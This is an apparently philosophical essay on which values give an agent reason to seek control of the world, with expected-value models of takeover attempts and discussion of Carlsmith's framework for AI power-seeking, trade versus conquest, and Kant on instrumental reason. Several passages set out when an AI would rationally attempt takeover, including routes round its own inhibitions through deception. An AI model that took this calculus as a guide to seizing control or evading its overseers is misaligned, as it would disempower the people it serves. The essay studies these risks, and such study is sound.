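The theorems about power don't specify the agent's values, so they can't show how much control a particular agent could use. Ruth, who wants to save the world's old forests, could use control over a dozen governments, while her neighbour Tom, who wants only to keep his garden alive, could do so with a hosepipe. Five features explain most of these differences: how far a value extends in space, how far it extends in time, whether limited resources can satisfy it, whether it matters who acts, and whether the value concerns outcomes at all.

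### Reach in space and time

Tom needs water, seeds and neighbours who don't spray weedkiller over the fence, while Ruth needs loggers on several continents to stop. But even a value that concerns a small part of the world can call for a lot of control. A distant war or a change in the climate could destroy Tom's garden, and to rule out every such threat he would need influence over armies and power stations. He needs much less control than that partly because he wants the garden to do well and doesn't require it to be safe from every conceivable threat.

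Values that extend further into the future also give an agent more reason to seek control. Someone who only wants coffee in five minutes has no use for an empire, because building one would take too long. Someone who cares about people living thousands of years from now has time to gain influence and then use it for a very long time. An agent that discounts the future falls in between. If it counts each year 5 per cent less than the year before, a benefit 50 years away has about 8 per cent of the weight of the same benefit today, and one 100 years away has about 0.6 per cent. Such an agent may care about the whole planet and still have little reason to seek control of it, because the benefits would come too late to matter much to the agent.

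Some writers on artificial agents think that a goal's reach also depends on how the agent understands it. A person who wants a cup on a table has in mind a certain cup, a certain table and the ordinary ways of moving one to the other. If she had to bring about world peace first, she would leave the cup where it was, because her goal never extended to a situation like that. Similarly, ordering ten coffees might make it 1 per cent more likely that at least one arrives, but most people never consider it, because they want a coffee and not the highest possible probability of getting one. On this account, a goal is large-scale only if the agent still holds it when circumstances are very different from usual.

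The same words can therefore describe two goals. Suppose trainers reward a machine for solving mathematical problems, and during training it can work on them only by thinking. It may come to want the problems solved by any means, or it may come to want to solve them by thinking. Only the first goal would give it a reason to turn the solar system into a computer to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture, as an AI does in a well-known thought experiment.

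Critics reply that the two machines might have the same goal and differ only in how thoroughly they pursue it, in which case restraint could disappear as agents become more capable. Narrow goals can also widen. Humans evolved in small groups, yet some now try to affect the whole world for centuries to come. These are good reasons not to assume a machine's goals will stay small, but the cup still seems an accurate picture of most of what people want from day to day. However, small goals can add up. Humanity came to dominate the planet without anyone planning it, largely because many people each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further.

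### How much is enough

Let x be the share of the world's resources that serves a value. The table compares an agent that has 1 per cent of them (x = 0.01) with one that has all of them (x = 1), on a scale where having no resources is worth 0 and full control is worth 1.

| Value of a share x | Worth of 1 per cent | Worth of full control | Full control compared with 1 per cent | Gain from a second 1 per cent |
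|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.01 | 1 | 100 times as much | 0.01 |
| √x | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times as much | 0.04 |
| Fully met at 1 per cent | 1 | 1 | The same | 0 |

Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and values each further life as much as the last, has a value like x. Ruth's may be closer to √x, if the first forests she protects shelter most of the rare species and later ones add fewer. Tom's value is fully met long before 1 per cent.

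With 1 per cent of the world, an agent with the square-root value has only a tenth of what it could have, and it needs a quarter of the world to get halfway. The drop from 100 times to 10 times therefore makes this value look much less demanding than it is. Diminishing returns alone don't make an agent content with a small share, but a ceiling does if it is low enough for the agent to reach with that share.

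*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought on how good the future could be, argues that upper limits on value are harder to find than they seem. It first considers views on which value is proportional to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are reachable in principle, so on such a view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources must also be used well, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others. An agent with such a value would want to decide what happens everywhere, because owning the resources would not be enough.

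Many people find this fanatical and conclude that value must have an upper limit. Forethought argues that such a limit often makes no practical difference. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is very large, then human actions change the total so little that the curve is practically straight over that range. The square root illustrates this. Suppose a million other worlds already contain as much of what Ruth values as hers ever could. The total is then √(1,000,000 + x). One per cent of her own world raises it by 0.000005 and the whole of it by 0.0005, which is 100 times as much, so value is again practically proportional to how much of her world she gets.

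She can avoid this by caring only about the difference that people on Earth make, with a low ceiling on it. But her value may still be very demanding, depending on how she treats bad things. Suppose she scores good and bad separately, each with its own limit, and thinks one flourishing solar system would be more than halfway to the best outcome. If she treats good and bad symmetrically, one solar system's worth of misery is more than halfway to the worst. A civilisation that filled every reachable star system with happy people, except for that one system's worth of misery, would then score less than half of the maximum. Forethought considers this separate scoring more natural. However, its argument is about which views are plausible accounts of what is good, and an agent acts on the values it actually has, which may be less systematic.

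The things an agent values can also multiply together. In a toy model from the same essay, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. If an agent takes control of the factors one at a time and sets each to 1, the expected value doubles each time, so the first factor adds only 0.03 and the last adds 0.5. For an agent with such values, controlling all five factors gives twice the expected value of controlling four.

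Defenders of the convergence thesis have a simpler argument against relying on satiable values. The desire for oxygen is satiable, since divers who run short will fight for it but don't hoard it once they have enough. But *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that an agent with many satiable wants and one insatiable want is insatiable overall. As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, even an agent that wanted only one car painted red could keep checking it and build defences to stop anybody from painting it blue.

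This is correct about what such an agent would prefer if control had no drawbacks, but it leaves out how strong the preference would be. Suppose Tom's garden has 99 per cent of the weight in his values and some open-ended cause has the other 1 per cent. With 1 per cent of the world, his total is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9901. With all of it, his total is 1. Controlling everything would improve his position by only about 1 per cent, and a mild dislike of governing could outweigh that. Extra certainty about the red car is worth similarly little once the car has been painted. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that a satiable agent may still be satisfied only by a whole galaxy, or may regard its neighbours as a threat. The height of a value's ceiling and the agent's other concerns therefore matter more than whether the value has a ceiling.

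Pursuing a value can also require worldwide reach but only a small share of the world's resources. Ending malaria means reaching every village where people catch it, but most of the world's resources would not help.

### Who acts

Suppose Ruth could break one promise today and cause five strangers to keep theirs. If she values promises being kept, no matter who made them, she should break hers. Control of the world would also be extremely useful to her, because she could enforce every agreement on Earth. If she instead values keeping her own promises, the strangers' promises give her no reason to break hers, and control would do little for her beyond preventing mishaps, such as missed trains, that stop her from keeping her word.

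Even so, if she wants to keep as many of her own promises as possible over her lifetime, she might break one now to reach a position where she would never have to break another. To rule that out, her value must be tied to the present act as well as to her, so that she cares about not breaking this promise.

Philosophers have debated the same structure in friendship. T. M. Scanlon holds that valuing friendship isn't mainly about creating more of it, since a man who betrayed one friend to make several new ones wouldn't show how much he valued it. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, replies that someone who thinks we should only ever promote value can agree. From each person's point of view, a friend's happiness counts for more than a stranger's because of the friends' shared history, and a present friendship counts for more than a possible future one. The betrayal therefore destroys more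 value than it creates from the betrayer's point of view. Hurka accepts that a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh this priority.

That concession matters because control of the world would affect billions of people. If Ruth gives her friend's happiness a thousand times the weight of a stranger's, the same benefit to each of 1,001 strangers still outweighs it. Extra weight for particular people also doesn't always limit ambition. Hurka counts egoism, which tells each person to promote only their own good, among the views on which value is to be promoted, and an egoist who wants boundless glory may have a use for controlling every country. Caring who acts gives an agent less use for control when the value attaches to particular acts, such as not lying to this friend. If it only makes some people count for more, it changes what the agent would do with control but may not reduce the demand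 for it.

### Acting well

An agent moved by virtues might escape instrumental convergence more completely. A person who wants to be honest asks how to act honestly now, and the answer seldom involves gaining power. She can be just as honest with little wealth or power as with a lot, so honesty gives her hardly any reason to seek the means on Bostrom's list.

The objection that some virtues need resources may not hold for generosity. A generous woman with a fortune can give more than one with a few coins, but if generosity lies in the share of her wealth a person is willing to give, the poor woman may be the more generous of the two. Wealth would then help the people who receive a woman's gifts more than it would help her to be generous.

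A more serious objection is that many virtues are ways of caring about outcomes. On Hurka's account, friendship consists largely of appropriate attitudes to the good and bad things in another person's life, and each attitude is worth less than the thing it is about. For example, a friend's success is worth more than your wanting her to succeed. Hurka cites Sydney Carton in *A Tale of Two Cities*, who goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves. Carton gives up any future love for her to secure her happiness, and Hurka thinks he is right that her happiness matters more. If benevolence has the same structure, a benevolent person should care more about people's lives going well than about being benevolent. Being benevolent towards everybody then again means caring about an outcome with unlimited reach, namely that everybody's life goes well.

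An agent might also treat its own virtue as an outcome to protect, and seek power so that nobody could ever corrupt it. This works only for virtues that permit the steps needed to gain power, because someone who lies her way into office to protect her honesty has already lost it. Competition may also matter, since agents that care about power may well tend to collect more of it than agents that don't. That would affect who ends up with power, but it wouldn't show that a virtuous agent would want to be in charge.

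So whether a virtue gives an agent reason to seek control depends on the virtue. Honesty, loyalty and patience give an agent little use for control, and they restrict how it may gain any. Benevolence and a love of justice can motivate it to seek as much influence as it can get honestly. For example, a person with all these virtues might run for office but wouldn't rig the vote.

### Values that control defeats

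Sometimes control would destroy what the agent wants, such as friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes friendship from love because love can go unreturned, whereas "unrequited friendship is senseless", since friends each have a special concern for the other. If Ruth controlled the world, she could command anyone's company. But people who couldn't safely refuse her would find it hard to convince her that their affection was freely given.

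Other people's self-government and a fair contest seem to be in the same position. Some resources usually help with both, since a people that governs itself needs peace and schools. Suppose the value of Ruth's share of the world, x, is √x × (1 − x), where √x represents the help she can give and 1 − x represents what remains for others to decide. The value is about 0.10 when she has 1 per cent of the world, peaks at 0.38 when she has a third, and falls to 0 when she has all of it. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how more power can be better up to a point and worse after it. The earlier table doesn't include this pattern.

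The natural reply is that Ruth would use her control to protect friendship, self-government and fair contests. How well this works depends on which of the three she values.

Having control without using it works best for contests between other people. A match is still fair if the referee could ruin it but doesn't. Ruth could supervise every chess tournament on Earth and leave the results alone. This approach fails for contests she wants to win herself, unless she gives up the power to affect the result. It also fails if she can't resist improving on what she sees. *Free to Optimize*, an essay on how a very powerful AI might help people, imagines one that can forecast that a person left to himself will make $999,750. Suppose it always tops up his earnings to $1 million. It adds only $250, but he would have ended up with the same million if he had stayed in bed, so his efforts no longer determine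 how much he has.

Friendship is harder to protect, because a controller may be tempted to supply it. In the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, which *Varieties of Doom* discusses, a superintelligence called CelestAI has instructions to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It creates friends for each person, and these friends are full people who exist solely to play a part in that person's life. Their affection may be sincere, but they never had the chance to become people who would rather spend time with others, and a reader who values freely given friendship will probably think something is missing. CelestAI could have introduced existing people to one another and let them decide whether to become friends. That would protect friendships between other people, but the controller still wouldn't know whether her own friends would stay if they could safely leave.

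The reply is weakest for self-government. If Ruth can overrule a country's decisions but chooses not to, its citizens get their way only because she happens to allow it. In Barry's terms, they are lucky but lack power. Someone who thinks only actual interference matters will say they still govern themselves as long as she doesn't interfere. But self-government seems to be a kind of power, and if so, she can't give it to them while keeping the ability to overrule them. She could permanently give up that ability, but then she would no longer control that part of the world.

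In one version of the reply that survives this, Ruth might take control temporarily to overthrow tyrants and then give it up for good. A temporary dictatorship could serve her values if she wants as many people as possible to govern themselves and really would hand over power, but not if she values not ruling over anybody. So a value that control defeats may still give an agent reason to take control temporarily when the value is counted across everyone, and it therefore matters here too whose action counts.

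### Which human values are like this

Most people say they want only a limited amount for themselves. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought 10 million dollars or less would be enough. Depending on the country, between 8 and 39 per cent wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger and to value power, success and independence.

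Economists objected that earlier research by Richard Easterlin had shown that wants grow as fast as incomes. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, answers that Easterlin had used selected parts of an American survey that offered people a list of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home. When Bain and Bongiorno analysed all the participants, those with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and many had none. Bain admits that ten goods are too few to settle whether people ever have enough, but about half of the participants also said that they didn't want a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. This account comes from one side of an ongoing dispute.

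Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, found similar moderation about things other than money. They asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal levels of happiness, freedom, health and other goods, with no practical limits. Answers clustered at 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum. More than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose unbroken happiness. When asked how long they would want to live if a pill could keep them young, 29.3 per cent chose forever, and the median answer was 120 years. Some participants may have thought the extremes undesirable, since a life without sadness would include no grief for the dead. This differs from having had enough, but it would give them equally little use for unlimited resources.

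The wish for power may partly be a wish for control over one's own affairs, which doesn't require control over anyone else's. People with plenty of choice in their own lives strive less for power over others, according to research by Ena Inesi and co-authors described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*.

These findings mainly cover what people want for themselves. Hornsey and colleagues also asked about ideals for society, including freedom from crime, and average scores again fell well short of the maximum. But none of these studies asked people how many strangers they would like to see cured of malaria, or how much forest would be enough. The answers might be quite different, because a person who has eaten enough has less reason to want another meal, while the thousandth sick child needs medicine as much as the first.

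The values most likely to call for control of everything are therefore impersonal and open-ended, such as wanting as much happiness or knowledge as possible, wanting nobody anywhere to suffer, or wanting the good things of the world to last forever. A minority of people want unlimited wealth or influence for themselves, and that desire is also likely to call for it. Valuing comfort, friendship, craftsmanship, a garden or keeping one's word mostly doesn't, and control would damage some of these things. Since most people care at least a little about strangers, nearly everyone probably has some value that more control would serve. How much weight people give that value relative to their others is largely unmeasured, and many may give it so little that even a modest sacrifice would deter them from seeking more control.

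## When the attempt is worth its price

An agent with a good use for control may still have something better to do than pursue it. In Ruth's case, the forests' chances are 0.30 if she does nothing, 0.50 with nature reserves and 1 under her control. The break-even chance of winning control is somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent.

Let p be the probability that the attempt succeeds if she makes it. (Whether someone with a tiny p is *able* to succeed is a separate matter.) If V stands for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, the attempt has the higher expected value only if

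p × V(control) + (1 − p) × V(failure) > V(best alternative).

As long as control is better than failure, this is the same as

p > (V(best alternative) − V(failure)) / (V(control) − V(failure)).

For Ruth the right-hand side is (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 29 per cent, assuming a failed attempt leaves the forests no worse off than if she had stayed at home. If angry governments would respond to a failed attempt by selling logging rights, cutting the forests' chances to 0.10, the break-even figure rises to 0.40/0.90, or 44 per cent, and her 40 per cent chance is no longer enough.

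The idea has appeared before in the debate about artificial agents. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) compared what an AI could expect from cooperating with what it could expect from aggression, which might succeed or fail.

### Break-even chances for three kinds of value

Suppose an agent can have a secure 1 per cent of the world's resources without a fight, but would be left with nothing if it tried to take control and failed. Its break-even chance of success depends on how much it values that 1 per cent compared with everything. The table shows this chance for the three value curves from the discussion of how much is enough, and then with one assumption changed at a time.

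| Situation | Value x | Value √x | Fully met at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is worth 0 and the world is undamaged | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| The conflict destroys a fifth of the world | 1.25% | 11% | 100% |
| The conflict destroys nine-tenths of it | 10% | 32% | 100% |
| The winner shares equally with three allies | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| The attempt subtracts 0.05, win or lose | 6% | 15% | Never |
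| Failure is as bad as control is good (−1) | 51% | 55% | 100% |

In the first row, the agent with the straight-line value should gamble its share if the chance of success is better than one in a hundred, while the square-root agent should do so only if the chance is better than one in ten. An agent whose value is fully met at 1 per cent has nothing to gain even from certain success, so it should not make the attempt if the attempt has any downside of its own.

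A conflict that destroys a fifth of the world hardly changes the thresholds, because the remaining four-fifths is still far more than 1 per cent. The prospect of a terrible failure matters much more. It pushes the first two agents to almost the same threshold, because they mainly have to consider how likely they are to end up at −1. An agent that wanted only to spread happiness might face such a failure if losing the war would leave billions of people in misery.

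### Carlsmith's framework

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out the conditions under which an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Most of them also apply to people.

Some of the conditions concern the agent. It must be able to make plans and choose among them, and its behaviour must come from that planning. A language model may be able to produce a good plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The agent must also stick to its plan, unlike the many people who resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. Finally, it must consider takeover as an option. An agent that doesn't consider it would usually have rejected it anyway, but sometimes an agent overlooks a plan it would have liked. For example, it may never occur to a man without a conscience to rob his elderly neighbour.

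The agent must also have at least one goal of causing something to happen in the world, and it must care about the result for long enough to win power and then use it. Carlsmith interprets the first condition broadly. An agent that wants only to do what an imaginary judge would approve of still meets it if the judge would want the agent to bring something about.

An agent that meets all these conditions may still have no good reason to attempt a takeover. That depends on five further factors:

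- satisfaction (S), how much the agent values its best option that doesn't involve takeover;
- ambition (A), how much it values the situation it would be in after succeeding;
- inhibition (I), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed;
- the probability of success (p);
- aversion to failure, which depends on how the agent values a failed attempt (F).

Carlsmith gives no formula. If an inhibition simply subtracts from the value of success, which he is careful not to assume, the earlier comparison becomes

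p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S.

For the agent with the straight-line value and a secure 1 per cent, A is 1, S is 0.01 and F is 0. If it dislikes the necessary lying and killing enough that I is 0.95, its break-even chance of success rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. If I is 0.995, the attempt would not be worth making even if success were certain. Carlsmith distinguishes inhibitions that the agent endorses, such as a considered policy of honesty, from those it would remove if it could, such as a phobia it thinks irrational. Both kinds affect the calculation in the same way for as long as the agent has them.

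In a 2025 restatement, Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. In the formula, the first lowers p and the second raises I, and neither has to be enough on its own.

### When success is not easy

Carlsmith's main criticism is of what he calls the classic argument for expecting AI takeover, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thinks it depends heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many routes.

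On that assumption, most of the formula no longer matters. If p is close to 1, the agent can ignore F. If there are many routes, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't cover, perhaps by deceiving people in a way that it doesn't classify as lying. The decision then depends only on whether A is greater than S, and even a slight use for control is enough to make it so. High probability and many routes often go together, but a single route could be almost certain to work and still require something the agent refuses to do.

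Carlsmith considers a version of Bostrom's paperclip-checking AI that wants only one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has one. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure of having its paperclip. If trying to take over had a 1 per cent chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, its chance of having a paperclip would fall to 99 per cent, so it would do better to leave the world alone.

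Takeover can be unattractive even when it is certain to work. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want to take it by bombing it flat, because she would then rule a wasteland. Or suppose a man wants to spend the next week with his family and to make one paperclip. Spending a month conquering the world would make the paperclip slightly more secure, but he would miss the week with his family. A defender of the classic argument can suppose that the agent is powerful enough to avoid the bombing and the month away, but each such reply assumes more power than the last.

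Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be able to take over easily if progress were very fast. But he rejects the step from "control would be useful" to "the agent will seek it" for agents that could fail, and the arithmetic supports him on this point.

### Trade and conquest

One reader of Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expected S to be close to zero for an AI that shared none of our values, since nothing we could offer would be worth much to it. Matthew Barnett, in another reply, takes nearly the opposite view. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of them. If it tried conquest instead, it would have to pay for a war, and everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AIs, would have a motive to fight back. If it lost the war,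 it might lose everything it had.

On the table's figures, if lawful trade could raise the agent's secure share from 1 to 5 per cent, the break-even chance of success would rise to 5 per cent for the straight-line value and 22 per cent for the square-root value. Another reader suggested that Barnett was only denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett disagreed and said that the benefits of conquest relative to compromise may also shrink as conquest becomes easier, so an agent might be able to take over easily and still end up one paperclip worse off than if it had compromised.

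He adds that his own values differ from those of almost everyone on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. If differing values were reason enough for conquest, history would contain far more attempts. This is good evidence about agents of roughly equal strength living under working laws, but much weaker evidence about an agent that could easily overpower everyone else, because no person has been in that position.

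Political scientists have a more general version of the argument. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war is destructive, so both sides would do better if they could agree beforehand on the division the war would have produced and keep what it would have destroyed. He then asks why rational states ever fight.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this bargaining model to AI. Suppose two sides each have a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. If their values are proportional to resources, both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 per cent. If their values are proportional to the square root of resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45, the same as a secure 20 per cent. They then have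 even more reason to settle, because they could agree on any division between 20–80 and 80–20.

But the same model contains the strongest answer to Barnett. What a party can get by bargaining depends on what it could get by fighting. Suppose one side would win a war with 99 per cent probability and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources. That side can expect about 98 per cent of the resources from fighting, so it has no reason to accept less in a settlement. Peace is still better for both sides, but the weaker one can hope for at most about 2 per cent. Goldstein notes that the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and that models of strategic conflict do not apply to humans who step on ant-hills. Trade beats conquest when other people can inflict heavy losses on a conqueror, and laws and alliances help them do that.

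The model also predicts war when the sides disagree about their chances. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division gives both that much. Fearon reports that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. The Japanese couldn't easily correct the Russians, because simply announcing their strength would have sounded like a bluff, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually severe between humans and AIs, whose abilities are hard to measure.

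Takeover needn't be violent, however. Barnett conceded that his argument covered only violent or unlawful takeover, not a peaceful handover of control. Another reader then imagined AIs inventing an ideology so appealing that people would willingly starve to support a robot economy. So lawfully accumulating property is sometimes a way of seeking control as well as an alternative to it. If Ruth could buy the forests, then the railways, and eventually enough of everything else that nobody could stop her, Barnett's objection would apply to her using an army but not to her seeking control through these purchases.

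### Influence short of control

An agent can promote its values without taking over the world, though people who ask whether it should take over often undervalue this option. The tastes and values of a society change all the time, and anyone can try to change them a little. Ruth could write a book that makes a million people love old forests. She is far more likely to gain some influence this way than to rule the world, and she can do it openly, whereas someone planning a coup has to hide what she wants.

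Seeking total control also doesn't obviously achieve more for the effort than seeking partial influence. An agent with 1 per cent of the world might have about 1 per cent of the influence over the future, with no sudden jump in value at 100 per cent. Suppose a bid for control takes ten years of Ruth's life and has a 5 per cent chance of success. If she gets nothing when she fails, her expected share is 5 per cent of the world, or 0.5 per cent for each year of work. If campaigning would reliably gain her 1 per cent for each year of work, it is twice as productive, and its advantage is larger if what she values has diminishing returns.

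This argument is convincing for agents that can make some difference by talking to people but are far from able to overpower them. It is weaker when an agent wants something that others will never voluntarily give it, such as all of their time. It also fails for the multiplicative values described earlier, where controlling the last of five factors adds more than controlling the first four. Persuasion may also change what people currently want without changing their deeper values, so its effects may not last.

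### If control is permanent

The fact that control of the world could last forever doesn't by itself favour the attempt. If the 1 per cent share would last just as long, permanence multiplies the value of both options equally and the thresholds stay the same. Permanence favours the attempt only if the small share would sooner or later be lost.

The break-even chance falls if a small share is easier to lose than full control. Suppose an agent with 1 per cent of the world has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing it for good, while control, once won, would last 10,000 years. The agent can expect to keep its share for about 100 years. If it values every year equally, its break-even chance falls by a factor of 100, to 0.01 per cent for the straight-line value, 0.1 per cent for the square-root value and 1 per cent for the value that was fully met. If it discounts each year by 5 per cent,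 its break-even chance for the straight-line value falls only from 1 per cent to about 0.84 per cent, because nearly everything it cares about happens before it is likely to lose its share.

So permanent control matters enormously to a patient agent with an insecure position. But the calculation assumes that an insecure agent can only lose. If one party will eventually end up with everything, a party that has 1 per cent of the world might be the winner. Suppose its chance of winning is also 1 per cent. Because every party ends up with all or nothing, diminishing returns no longer matter, and the break-even chance is 1 per cent for all three kinds of value. The agent should choose whichever plan gives it the best chance of winning, which may or may not be an early bid for control.

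### If a rival would take everything

An agent has less to lose from an attempt when a rival is bent on conquest. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival will take the agent's 1 per cent share, and the agent values that outcome at zero, the break-even chances in the first row of the table become a tenth as large. The agent whose value is fully met at 1 per cent would have refused any gamble while its share was safe, but its break-even chance is now 10 per cent. If the rival is certain to take everything, an attempt with any chance of success is worth making.

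Tom, who wants only to keep his garden alive, could be in this position if the rival meant to pave the whole planet. But he would have to check that the rival is that destructive, since most conquerors have little interest in gardens. He should also compare his own bid for control with every other way of stopping the rival, such as joining a defensive alliance, because preventing one party from controlling the world is a much smaller task than controlling it oneself.

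Fear of a rival can also create the danger it responds to. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may not live to deal with him again.

He turns this into a condition for two states. Let *pf* be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *ps* its chance if B attacks first. Let CA and CB be the costs of war to A and B, as shares of what they are fighting over. No peaceful division can hold if

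pf − ps > CA + CB.

Suppose striking first raises A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 of the total by fighting. A will attack unless peace gives it more than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the total. B also has a 0.7 chance if it attacks first, so it wants more than 0.6 too, and together they want more than the total. Both would still be better off with a peaceful division than with a war, if they could make the division binding.

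Fearon doubts that many wars fit this extreme case. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks that first-strike advantages more often leave less room for agreement and so make other disputes harder to settle. Preventive war seems to him more common. In such a war, a declining power attacks before a rising one becomes too strong, because nothing will hold the rising power to a promise of restraint later. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive attacks, preventive wars and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Control of the world would affect future bargaining power more than anything else could, so a stable compromise over it is especially difficult. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that problems of this kind create a significant risk of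 pre-emptive war over advanced AI.

When two agents compete for control, each may be right that trying to win is its best course, given what the other will do. That gives both a reason to look for inspections, alliances or some other substitute for an authority that could restrain them, before either one moves. Each should consider those efforts among its alternatives.

### A case where the attempt is best

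Suppose an agent wants as many happy lives as possible, values each further life as much as the last, and has no scruples about conquest. It can keep a secure 1 per cent of the world's resources, or it can bid for control with a 10 per cent chance of success. The war would destroy half the world's resources, and defeat would leave the agent with nothing. The attempt therefore gives it an expected 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 of the original resources, five times its secure share. Unless it has a better option, such as trade that would bring it more than 5 per cent, the agent should make the attempt by its own standards, even if the war would be immoral.

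One such case shows that seeking control of the world can be an agent's best option, but small changes to its assumptions can reverse the result. If defeat would cause as much misery as success would bring happiness, the attempt is worth 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.90 × 0.5 = −0.40. If the chance of success is one in a thousand, the attempt is worth 0.0005, a twentieth of the secure share. Almost everyone alive has a far smaller chance than that, and their best alternative is an ordinary life with some influence.

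## Whether rationality requires the attempt

An agent that turns down its best option does worse by its own standards than it could have, but that may not make it irrational. People knowingly settle for the second-best washing machine or stay an hour too long at a party, and we don't usually call them irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* starts from a clearer kind of failure, in which a person's attitudes don't fit together. For example, someone believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. To show that Ruth would be irrational not to seek control, one needs a principle under which caring about the forests and declining to seek control conflict in a similar way.

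### Kant's three conditions

The usual candidate dates from 1785. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in his power, so far as reason decisively influences what he does. Lee, in *Kant on the Hypothetical Imperative*, writes this out as a series of nested conditions. Slightly simplified, it reads:

If reason decisively influences an agent, then whenever the agent wills an end, the agent also wills every means that is necessary to that end and within the agent's power.

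The principle applies to any end. A doctor who doesn't intend what he believes necessary to cure his patient fails in the same way as a poisoner who doesn't intend what he believes necessary to kill his victim. The principle is therefore general enough to support a claim about agents with all sorts of values.

Kant also called the principle analytic, meaning roughly that it is true because of what "willing" means. It is better to read him as describing what rationality requires, because his remark about the influence of reason allows for people who will an end without willing the means. People do seem to fail in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is his only way out, yet sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. Taken literally, Kant's claim would make such failures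 impossible. If Ruth didn't seek control, that could show only that she had never willed the forests' survival, and nobody could accuse her of irrationality.

His first condition is that the agent wills the end, which is closer to intending it than to wanting it. A person can coherently want a BMW without intending to do the kind of job that would pay for one. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, likewise finds no genuine requirement to take the means to something one merely desires. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, lists many reasons why people don't pursue what they want. They may want other things more, doubt that they would succeed, think the desire unworthy, or just be lazy.

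Ruth values the forests for their own sake, but this doesn't settle what she intends. If she intends to do what she can for them with the money and years she has, buying reserves is a way of doing that. If she intends that every old forest on Earth survive, she has taken on much more. Most people hold their largest values in the more modest way. They would love to see the end of malaria but have never set out to end it. The theorems about power begin with an agent's preferences over outcomes, so Kant's principle applies to the agents they describe only once those agents have also formed intentions.

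The agent must also believe that the means is indispensable. This condition is Korsgaard's (1997) correction, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, to Kant, who required that the means actually be indispensable. Ruth doesn't believe that control is indispensable, because she has reserves.

Even if an agent believes that control is indispensable to her ends, rationality may not require her to seek it. *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005) adds the condition that she must believe the means won't come about unless she intends it. For example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten, for which she must be awake at six. But she is getting up at five anyway to feed the corgis, so she needn't intend to be awake at six. Similarly, Ruth might believe that only a world government can save the forests. If she expects other people to set one up without her, she can intend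 the forests to survive without intending to set up a government herself.

Timing also matters. A new doctoral student knows she will have to submit final paperwork to get her degree, but she can trust that in a few years she will form the intention to submit it. Raz infers from such cases that opportunities for this sort of incoherence may be very rare.

An agent that insists on certainty has an end that no available means can achieve, including control. Suppose Ruth intends to guarantee that nobody ever fells an old forest. Reserves can't guarantee that, so control might seem indispensable. But a ruler can lose power or die, so control can't guarantee it either.

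Kant's last condition is that the means is in the agent's power. Suppose Ruth believes that only control would save the forests and that she cannot get it. The principle doesn't require her to take an impossible means. Her intention to save the forests then seems out of place, though she can still hope to save them. Having an aim falls between hoping and intending. A man might believe that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he won't do, but think there is a tiny chance of arriving on time by bicycle. The encyclopedia suggests that he can rationally have the aim of arriving on time even if he can't rationally intend it.

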